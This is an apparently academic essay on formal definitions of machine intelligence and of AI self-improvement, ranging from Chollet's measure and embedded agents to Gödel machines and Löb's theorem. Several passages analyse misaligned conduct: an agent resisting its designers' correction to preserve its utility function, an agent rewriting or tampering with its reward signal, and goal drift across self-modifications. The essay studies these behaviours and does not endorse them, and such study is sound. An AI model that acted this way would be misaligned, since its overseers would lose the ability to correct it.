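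intelligence = the average, over a set of tasks, of ω × θ × the sum over C of p(C) × GD / (P + E)

- θ (theta) is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and ω (omega) is the value somebody places on reaching it.
- C is a *curriculum*, a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. A system that often fails to learn therefore scores lower.
- P stands for prior knowledge. It is the share of the information in the shortest solution that the system has before training.
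- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the shortest solution.
- GD is *generalisation difficulty*. Take the system as it was before training, together with the shortest program that gets every training case right. GD is the share of the solution's information that is still missing.

The last component, generalisation difficulty, is high when the simplest rule for the training cases needs a lot of changes before it works on new ones. For example, a learner that has to label points on a line sees in training that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

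Now suppose a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, θ and ω are both 1, and three systems are certain to reach the required skill:

| System | Prior knowledge P | Experience E | Generalisation difficulty GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience is greater than 1 because information counts each time the system receives it, until the system absorbs it. The lookup table starts with everything it needs, so its score is 0. A system that filled its table by training on every possible case would also score 0, because no new cases would be left to generalise to. A system that memorised only some cases would probably fail on the others and never reach the required skill. Under the Legg-Hutter measure, by contrast, a table and a learner with the same policy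 get the same score.

But the formula also penalises useful knowledge. If the quick learner keeps its new skill and an examiner measures it again from that point, it scores close to 0 on the same task. Chen's complaint that learning efficiency ranks children above adults is about this effect. Chollet could reply that children are better at acquiring skill, even though adults have more of it. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

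Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, for example, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised too, so any measure needs a stated range of tasks. The values ω serve partly the same purpose as the Legg-Hutter weights, but Chollet openly treats them as subjective.

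Chollet's formula doesn't include computing time either, though he lists time, energy and risk as possible additions. Two systems that learn equally well from the same data get the same score even if one takes a thousand times as long.

### When the world runs the program

Bounded optimality still assumes that nothing can happen to the machine. Orseau and Ring remove this assumption. They start by averaging over all computable worlds, as Legg and Hutter do, and limiting the program's memory and computing steps, as bounded optimality does. At each step, the program outputs an action and the program to use next, so a good agent has to choose good successors.

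They then put the program inside the world in two stages. A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the world, which can change both before the next step, but a separate computer of unlimited power still runs the code. Such an agent can predict that people will update its program, which AIXI can't do even in principle. If the agent is *space-time-embedded*, the world runs the code as well. The value of its history so far is

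V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = the sum, over all πₜ, of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

- π₁ is the initial program, and πₜ is what the world has turned it into by step t.
- ρ (rho) gives the probability of each next state. It can be a mixture of all computable worlds, adjusted for what we know about our own.
- u is the utility of the history up to that point, between 0 and 1.
- γₜ (gamma) is the weight of step t, and these weights add up to 1.

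The best agent is the initial program with the highest V(π₁) among those no longer than a fixed number of bits.

A designer chooses π₁, and from then on the world computes everything, including whatever we would call the agent's decisions. The length limit applies only to π₁, so the program may grow later. The definition needs no separate time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. Like bounded optimality, it ranks programs, and like the Legg-Hutter measure, it can average over all computable worlds.

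The Legg-Hutter measure gives the same score to two programs that choose the same actions for as long as they run, even if one makes its computer so hot that the computer has a 1/2 chance of breaking down after each step. Suppose a program earns a utility of 1 at each of three equally weighted steps if it is still running. The program that overheats its computer has an expected value of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58, while the other program's is 1.

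Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as one pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one expected to protect it longest. Protecting the heart may require sophisticated behaviour, even though no part of the square has to represent that goal.

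When an agent's code is part of the world, there is also no agent that eventually does as well as every other in all worlds. For any agent, some world always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The ranking of agents therefore still depends on the weights in ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that we lack insight into what ρ is for our universe.

They also leave out the question of how an agent should reason about itself. They calculate each initial program's value from the outside and pick the highest, whether or not that program ever reasons about its own future. An agent inside the world can't do this so easily. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) reports on a response by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who agree that embedded agents fit the real world better. But they show that in one model based on formal logic, faulty reasoning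 about its future versions can let an agent put off an important task forever.

### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal agents that reason about themselves. AIXI predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but treats those actions as coming from outside that world. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but separately from the world. The paper's agents instead use a single mixture of *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent's actions can then be evidence about the rest of the universe.

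This matters most when the universe contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the copy's choice is fixed, defecting always scores higher, so defection is the solution in classical game theory. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates if it thinks the probability that their choices match is above 5/7.

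The two answers come from rival decision theories. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it causes, and *evidential decision theory* evaluates it by what one should expect after learning that one has taken it. Meulemans and colleagues argue for evidential reasoning in embedded agents, although philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Scoring rewards with the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't settle the matter, even though two cooperating copies earn more than two defecting ones. Each environment in that measure is a fixed program, but the opponent in this game changes with the agent being tested, so the game against one's own copy isn't a single environment.

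The simplicity prior gives these agents a reason to expect others like them. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, specifying the programs of two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000 bits, but specifying two copies takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

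Their agents' predictions converge to the truth if the mixture includes the actual universe, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This is hard to satisfy. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so its mixture contains no world with another AIXI in it. Meulemans and colleagues use *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. These allow the mixture to include universes that contain the agents themselves, and the agents can predict one another consistently.

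Meulemans and colleagues suggest that these agents could set a gold standard for agents that learn among other agents. Their work adds a coherent account of self-prediction, but it doesn't solve the problem of computing limits, because the agents rely on a reflective oracle, which no ordinary computer can provide.

### What counts as the agent

To score an agent, examiners must first decide where it ends and its world begins. Orseau and Ring point out that this boundary may blur as soon as an embedded agent starts to run. In their formula, πₜ can be the agent's own cells, a part of the grid it has moved to, or even the whole world.

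A recent test of a language model raised the same question in practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It belongs to a series of benchmarks that began in Chollet's paper. It compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need. A model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

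The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condense long histories. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
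|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the setting without reasoning scored 34 points higher with the adapter than maximum effort did with the standard harness. The article also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

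OpenAI had already objected to the test conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of a long history. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with that harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's memory settings. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its models train and work with them.

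ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But it now reports both scores, because they measure different things. This seems right, since a policy depends on everything the agent has seen and done, so the same model with a different memory is a system with a different policy. The model scored 62.7 per cent with its own notes and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory system. Neither score measures the model alone, because it can't play without some harness.

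The agent's boundary also affects comparisons with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, which is a reason to let the model keep its reasoning. But they had no scratch pad or code interpreter in ARC Prize's tests. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Writing those programs counts as self-modification if the agent includes its files, but as a change to its surroundings if the agent is only the model.

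## When a self-modification counts as an improvement

Once examiners have decided what belongs to an agent, they can enter the agent before a change and the agent after it in the same ranking. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call a change a *strict improvement* if the changed agent scores higher. If p is the old program, q is the new one and J is the score, the condition is

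J(q) > J(p)

so a tie doesn't count. The condition means nothing until someone chooses J, which may even be a score that no program can compute. Suppose a program takes 15 seconds to find the right answer to a question, and a change cuts this to 7.5 seconds. If J is 1 for any program that eventually answers correctly, both versions score 1 and nothing has improved. If J allows only ten seconds, the score rises from 0 to 1. Two scores can even disagree about every change in a series. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which each step raises the score on a limited test and lowers the true score.

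### Six changes and four standards

Suppose a capable but imperfect agent can make six different changes to itself. We can judge each change by four standards:

- Predictive success: the agent's log loss on what it observes, averaged over possible worlds.
- The Legg-Hutter measure: the agent's expected reward, with simpler environments weighted more.
- The embedded measure: Orseau and Ring's expected utility for a program that its own world runs.
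- Original goals: how well the change serves what the old agent wanted, according to the old agent's beliefs.

"Undecided" means that the standard gives a verdict only after somebody supplies a further detail, such as the weights of the worlds.

| Change | Predictive success | Legg-Hutter measure | Embedded measure | Original goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers in half the time | No change | No change | Improvement if delay is costly | Improvement if delay is costly |
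| Avoiding novel observations | Improvement | Usually damage | Undecided | Undecided |
| Gaining in one environment and losing in another | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Rewriting the reward signal | Slight improvement | Undecided | Undecided | Damage, unless the signal was the goal |
| Replacing the prior | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No expected improvement with unlimited computation; otherwise undecided |
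| Becoming better only at making later changes | Improvement if used in time | Improvement if used in time | Improvement if used in time | Undecided |

**Speed.** A faster program that gives the same answers has the same policy, so it scores no higher under a standard whose environments pause until it answers. If the world keeps changing in the meantime, speed can help, as it did for the mail-sorting machine. *From Grind to Grasp* offers a way to count speed without deciding how much it is worth. A system's *grasp* is the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed limit on outside information. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, using no more work. The faster program therefore dominates the slower one. But dominance is only a partial order. One chess engine may play better with little computation and another with a lot,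 in which case neither dominates.

An agent that modifies itself to avoid anything new lowers its prediction loss, as it would in a dark room. Under the Legg-Hutter measure, this usually makes the agent worse, because it gives up every reward it would have had to look for. The change does help in worlds full of traps, and it may help an agent that previously explored too much. In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, an agent that has to protect its heart might do well to keep away from unfamiliar patterns. Whether the change serves the agent's original goals depends on what those goals are. For example, a doctor looking for a cure needs new observations more than a night watchman does.

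Trade-offs between environments are common in practice. *RSI-Env* (2026) tests AI agents that try to improve themselves. In one run, the agent's goal was to become better in general, and it received no benchmark scores along the way. It changed its harness but not the model's weights.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 65.2% | 73.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 53.3% | 56.7% |
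| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.0% | 77.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks, three attempts) | 12.4% | 9.0% |
| Plain average | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Average with SimpleQA counted twice | 59.0% | 58.7% |

The agent improved if the four benchmarks are weighted equally and got worse if factual questions are given double weight. When the goal was knowledge instead, SimpleQA rose to 88.0 per cent and GPQA Diamond fell to 53.0 per cent. Only a partial order avoids choosing weights, but under it neither change counts as an improvement or a decline.

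**Reward.** Suppose the agent rewrites its reward signal so that it always reads 1. The signal becomes easy to predict, which lowers the log loss a little. The effect on the Legg-Hutter score depends on where the agent interferes. If it alters the signal after receiving it, the environment still sends the same rewards, but the agent can no longer learn which actions earn them. If it tampers with the device that sends the signal, the extra rewards count fully toward the score, because that device is part of the environment. Under the embedded measure, the result depends on whether the utility function, which someone has to specify, refers to the signal or to the world behind it.

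Leike and Hutter showed that changing an agent's prior can move it from near the top of the Legg-Hutter ranking to near the bottom. The reverse change is an enormous improvement. The verdict in the last column follows from the log score, but showing this takes a longer argument.

**Later changes.** An ability that the agent never uses doesn't count as an improvement under any of the four standards. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step. It can spend the next 20 steps, earning nothing, on a better method of revising its program, and then use that method to earn 0.8 per step. This raises its total from 50 to 64 if 100 steps are left, but lowers it from 25 to 24 if only 50 are left. Whether the change is an improvement by the agent's original goals is undecided however much time is left, because an agent that is better at changing itself may also change its goals.

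### Whose standard applies

An agent with new goals may approve of a change that the old agent would have rejected. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied what agents do when they can change their policies or goals at will. In one of their examples, a program plays chess for reward through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that equals 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

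- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent also judges by its present utility function, but takes into account that the changed agent will choose the later actions.

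Suppose ten games remain. The program would win six of them as it is, and none if it no longer cared about winning.

| Agent | Value it expects from keeping its utility function | Value it expects from replacing it | Games it goes on to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 6 or 0 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent,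 at least in the situations the agent reaches.

The theorem allows some self-modifications, such as a realistic agent adopting a faster program that behaves the same way. The model assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that the environment doesn't react to the modification itself. If opponents could read the chess program and resigned to any program whose goal wasn't to win, it would win more games by giving up that goal. Embedded agents can face situations like this, so applying the result to them requires further argument.

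Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function, and they call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". They assume that this function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, a realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals from people has a reason to stop learning, because adopting new goals would make it less likely to achieve its present ones.

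A realistic agent may also remove its own tendency to explore. Suppose the cautious agent at the two doors has a built-in rule to try every door once. If it gives door B only a 1 per cent chance of yielding 10, it expects to earn slightly more by ignoring that door, so deleting the rule is an improvement by its own standard. If door B does yield 10, the agent earns 90 less because of the deletion. The error comes from the agent's mistaken beliefs, which are part of its standard, rather than from its goals.

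The old agent's standard can be wrong, but the new agent's is no more reliable, since a hedonistic agent can give itself the highest score for losing every game. Using each version's standard to judge the next doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose version 1 of a program gives accuracy three times as much weight as speed, while version 2 weights them equally.

| Version | Accuracy | Speed | Score by version 1's standard | Score by version 2's standard |
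|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 78 | 50 | 71 | 64 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 62.5 | 65 |

Each version scores higher than its predecessor by the predecessor's standard. But by version 1's standard, version 3 is worse than the program that started the series. A realistic version 1 would have foreseen this and rejected version 2, but one that checked only version 2's performance would have accepted it.

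Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish two kinds of drift. In *intent drift*, an agent's priorities move away from its intended goals. In *evaluator drift*, the criteria for judging updates change. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for models that revise themselves, measures drift from the initial model rather than the preceding one. If each of ten updates changes the answers to 2 per cent of questions, no update exceeds a limit of 5 per cent, but a comparison with the initial model may show that as many as 20 per cent of the answers have changed.

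However, the initial version shouldn't always determine what counts as an improvement, because people's goals change too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates changes that people have authorised from unauthorised drift. It also requires that examiners can test the standard independently of the rule under revision. This requirement seems right for anyone who wants to oversee such a system, but it means that people have to supply the standard themselves and can't get it from a definition of intelligence.

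### Greater ability and different goals

A modified program that wins fewer games of chess may have become worse at chess or may now have a different goal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that ability and goals can vary separately. If a system can work out how many paperclips each possible action would lead to, having it take the action with the highest number makes it a paperclip-seeking agent. A system with general enough predictions could serve almost any other goal in the same way. The paperclip agent has no reason to adopt a different goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. It does have a reason to become more capable, as do agents with most other goals.

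Optimisation power only partly separates an agent's ability from its goals. It depends on the share of outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. If the agent likes all outcomes equally, that share is 1 and its optimisation power is 0 bits, so the chess program gains nothing by setting its utility to 1. But if an agent adopts as its goal whichever one of 1,024 outcomes was going to happen anyway, it gets its favourite outcome and scores 10 bits without doing anything.

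We can prevent this by judging both versions by the old preferences, but then an agent that has become much more capable and now pursues something else would just look incompetent. It is more informative to test each version both with an assigned goal and when left alone. A program that used to win 60 per cent of its games might now win 80 per cent when told to win, and hardly play at all otherwise. Its ability has increased, but its goals have changed, and the change is disastrous by the old program's preferences.

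The Legg-Hutter measure tests an agent on assigned goals, since every environment comes with its own rewards. Such a test works only if the agent still tries to achieve those goals after it is modified. If the modified agent lost when told to win, the examiner couldn't tell from the result alone whether it was unable or unwilling to win.

### Why an ideal agent keeps its prior

Changing a prior raises the same question as changing a utility function, because the agent has to judge the new prior by the old one. Suppose the forecaster in the two-room example gives the steady world a weight of 3/4 and considers changing this to 1/4 before the first observation. By its present weights, it expects to lose 0.81 bits if it keeps them and 1.60 bits if it switches. A forecaster that started with a weight of 1/4 would also expect to lose 0.81 bits if it kept that weight and 1.60 bits if it switched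 to 3/4, so each expects to do best with the prior it already has.

The argument holds for any two priors:

1. An agent's prior gives it a probability for every possible sequence of observations.
2. With unlimited computation, the agent can report exactly these probabilities at every step.
3. Under the log score, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probabilities it believes, as in the example of the 80 per cent chance of rain.
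4. If the agent adopted another prior, it would report different probabilities or the same ones. Its expected loss, calculated from its present beliefs, would therefore rise or stay the same.

In symbols, let ξ (xi) be the agent's present mixture of worlds and ν (nu) the mixture under another prior. Then

expected loss with ν − expected loss with ξ = relative entropy between ξ and ν ≥ 0

Learning from experience is not an exception, because the forecaster's original prior already determined how it would respond to each observation. When it sees where the food is at step 2, it changes the weights of the two worlds by Bayes' rule. The argument assumes that forecasts don't influence what happens. With the coin whose bias depended on the forecast, a forecaster could expect a lower loss by exaggerating.

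The conclusion is about what the agent expects, and the agent may be wrong. If the two-room world is in fact alternating, switching priors would reduce the forecaster's loss from 2 bits to 0.42. Someone who knew this would call the switch an improvement, but the forecaster couldn't have expected it to be one.

The same reasoning applies to actions. An agent that already follows the policy with the highest expected reward can't expect to find a better one by changing its prior, so even terrible priors are stable. Leike and Hutter's agent with a dogmatic prior has no reason to adopt a prior that would change its policy, even if the change would move it almost to the top of the Legg-Hutter ranking.

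### How a new prior can still be an improvement

Real agents have limited computation, so they can't always report what their prior implies. Suppose the forecaster needs ten seconds to work out its prediction for step 2 but has to answer within one, and reports a probability of 1/2 whenever its time runs out. It then loses 1 bit. With a cruder prior, it might compute a probability of 0.7 for the blue room almost at once. By the forecaster's original weights, the expected loss is then 0.82 bits, slightly more than the ideal 0.81 but much less than 1. The new prior is an improvement by the old prior's standard because the forecaster couldn't compute the old prior's prediction in time.

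A different reference machine can help for a similar reason. *From Grind to Grasp* describes earlier work by Sunehag and Hutter, who started with one reference machine and studied how to construct better ones. They consider a machine better if programs with high utility are short on it, and a program's speed and memory use can affect its utility. Suppose a useful program takes 30 bits to write on the old machine and 5 on the new one. There are about a billion strings of 30 bits and only 32 of 5 bits, so an agent that tries short programs first will find it much sooner on the new machine. But program length on such a machine reflects usefulness, so an agent that also used length to decide how probable a world is might start to believe in worlds because those beliefs are useful.

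Limited agents also need a way to recognize that more computation would help them. An agent whose plans assume that it will always find the best action will see no benefit in a faster processor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes agents that model themselves, partly so that they can evaluate increases in their own resources.

An agent with unlimited computation can still have room to improve by an outside standard. An examiner might judge the agent by records of a thousand similar worlds, or by a Legg-Hutter measure with a different reference machine. But the agent won't necessarily care about the examiner's standard. If it believes the examiner knows more about the world, it can treat the examiner's advice as an observation and update on it without adopting a new prior. Otherwise, its own beliefs give it no reason to switch priors.

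### Doing better and getting better at improving

People use "self-improvement" for several different things. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any gain a system makes during use by exploiting feedback, even if the system only does more computation. A language model may do better by generating 100 answers and picking the most common one, but it hasn't modified itself. Gong and colleagues would call this *local improvement*, because nothing carries over to the next task. They contrast it with *persistent adaptation*, in which a change affects later tasks, and *recursive development*, in which a system changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept later changes.

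Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit Yudkowsky with defining *recursive self-improvement* as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, and not just its performance on tasks. They also describe three levels proposed by Roman Yampolskiy. At the first level, a system only modifies itself, as a computer virus does when it rewrites its own code. At the second, weak improvement, a system gets better within a fixed method, such as a search for better neural network designs. At the third, strong improvement, the method of improving also gets better. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the third level.

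What follows from an increased capacity to improve depends on how large it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the number k from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. For an agent, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose the first round of changes is worth 10 units:

| k | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 10 | Total after ten rounds |
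|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 23.6 | 159 |

The agent improves in every row, but its gains grow only in the last row. With a k of 0.5, its total would never exceed 20 units, however many rounds it had. Yudkowsky offers k as a metaphor and doesn't claim that agents behave like uranium.

The calculation requires a scale on which equal gains represent equal improvements at every level, and few formal definitions provide one. A Legg-Hutter score can't exceed 1, so equal gains can't continue forever, even if an agent's practical achievements keep growing. Whether improvement speeds up or levels off may therefore depend on the measure.

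Definitions can also make self-improvement impossible by setting the wrong condition. Matt Mahoney required an isolated system to increase its Kolmogorov complexity. If the system is deterministic, its original program and the number t are enough to describe its state after t steps, and t takes about log₂ t bits to write. Its complexity can therefore rise by little more than 40 bits in a trillion steps. Selmer Bringsjord required a machine to turn itself into one that can compute what no Turing machine can. Yudkowsky objects that a program could rewrite itself for a week and emerge with powerful new technologies without meeting either condition. Carnap would have said that these definitions are exact but not similar enough to the concept people wanted to clarify.

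### Comparing the procedures that produce learners

Several 2026 definitions turn the distinction into comparisons that researchers can make. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *learner*, which performs the task, the *learning procedure*, which turns experience into changes to the learner, and the *improver*, which revises the learning procedure. In the paper's main example, a robot keeps failing to grasp an object. Adding a corrected grasp to the robot's training data improves the learner. Changing the rule for which failed grasps need correction revises the learning procedure, and the person or system that changes that rule is the improver.

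If L is the old learner and L′ the new one, the learner has improved when J(L′) > J(L). To compare learning procedures P and P′, researchers apply both to copies of the same starting learner with the same resources and then score the results. The procedure has improved when J(P′) > J(P), where J(P) is the score of the learner that P produces. With invented success rates, the comparisons might look like this:

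| Claim | What researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The learner improved | The robot after and before training | 60% against 40% |
| The learning procedure improved | Robots trained from the same start by the new and old procedures | 70% against 60% |
| The improver improved | Robots trained by procedures that the improver devises with and without what it learned from earlier repairs | 75% against 70% |
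| The improver helped to improve itself | Robots trained with the help of the revised improver, the improver before revision, and an improver revised without the acquired knowledge | 80% against 75% and 77% |

Luo and colleagues call a system recursive only if it achieves both of the last two results on new failures. A revision made without the acquired knowledge reaches 77 per cent, so only the remaining 3 points are due to that knowledge. A fixed improver could keep producing better procedures for years without meeting either requirement. A human designer who gets better at revising the robot's training doesn't make the robot recursive either. No one had yet isolated a gain due to recursion in any of the physical systems that Luo and colleagues reviewed.

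*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction with two equations, one for how the improver updates the learner and another for how the improver changes. It separates *mechanistic recursion*, where a system revises its improver, from *improver gain*, where the revised improver is better. A system that rewrites its improver in every round has mechanistic recursion even if the improver is getting worse.

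A ranking of policies can hide differences in how agents learn. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard learning algorithm follows a single policy throughout, even though it responds differently to the same situation as it learns. The Legg-Hutter measure therefore includes the benefits of learning in an agent's score, but doesn't separate them from other sources of performance. An agent that starts out skilled and never learns can score the same as one that starts out clumsy and learns quickly. Testing the procedures on matched learners reveals the difference.

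*From Grind to Grasp* also counts the work needed to make improvements. A system shows positive *recursive gain* if it helps to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that achieves a bigger one from the same resources and information. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one successor to the next. A system is getting better at improving if three comparable improvements take 100, 80 and 64 hours of computation, and worse if they take 100, 150 and 225. Even in the second case, progress speeds up if the number of computers doubles each time and they can divide the work evenly, because the improvements then take 100, 75 and 56 hours by the clock.

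## Whether an agent can prove or test that a change is an improvement

Even with an exact definition of improvement, it may be impossible to tell which changes meet it. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually prints a 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise. The old program stops without printing anything. The new one searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and if it finds such a number, it prints a 1 and stops. The new program is an improvement only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so we can't tell whether it is one without settling that unsolved problem. An agent that wants to make only real improvements therefore needs some way to recognise them, such as a proof or a test.

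### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The *Gödel machine*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a *proof searcher*. Both belong to the code that it can rewrite.
2. The code includes axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial state, the costs of computing, the rewards, the environment and the utility function, as well as the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The initial state includes the code itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain enough information to print itself.
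3. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs line by line. They can add only axioms, consequences of earlier lines, and facts read from the machine's own memory, so an invalid step can't get in.
4. These small programs also propose rewrites. The searcher is looking for a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the proposed rewrite at a particular time has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
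5. If the searcher finds such a proof in time, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

A machine that leaves its code as it is continues to search for rewrites. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. It finds a rewrite that takes 20 steps to install and deletes the searcher, after which the machine would earn 1.5 per step, for a total of 1,470. But if the machine waited, it would find a better rewrite after 100 steps, which also takes 20 steps to install and would then let it earn 2 per step. Waiting would earn 1,860, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal. But the comparison covers only what the machine's own searcher would have found, so somebody else might know a better rewrite.

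The machine doesn't always have to calculate the two utilities. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time it takes to install the change.

The initial searcher divides its time among the small programs according to fixed probabilities, and doubles each program's time from one phase to the next. It is slower than the best small program by at most a constant factor, but that factor is around 10¹⁵ if the best program has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The machine can avoid this delay by rewriting the searcher, but it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof that the rewrite is an improvement.

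Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must therefore ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. But people often adopt changes without a proof. An engineer who tries a new tool for a month and works faster has a good reason to keep it.

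A proof about the environment is also only as reliable as the axioms it starts from. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that an agent based on proof must assume a prior over environments, so its conclusions about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. For example, a Gödel machine whose axioms included Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior might correctly prove that it should never press the right button. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false.

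### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

Suppose a robot presses a button only after proving that doing so is safe. It considers handing control to a faster robot that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The old robot can prove that the new one will press a button only if it has a proof that pressing it is safe. To conclude that the press will be safe, the old robot also needs to know that whatever its axioms prove is true.

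A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents it from proving this in general. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem for systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then X".
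2. If the system could prove S, it could also prove that S is provable, and so could prove X. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then X is provable".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if X is provable, then X". Together these give "if S is provable, then X".
4. But that sentence is S, so the system has proved S.
5. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and so it proves X.

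The robot can thus prove "if it is provable that this button is safe, then it is safe" only for buttons that it can already prove safe. It could check every button in advance, but then it would have little use for a faster successor. If it could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

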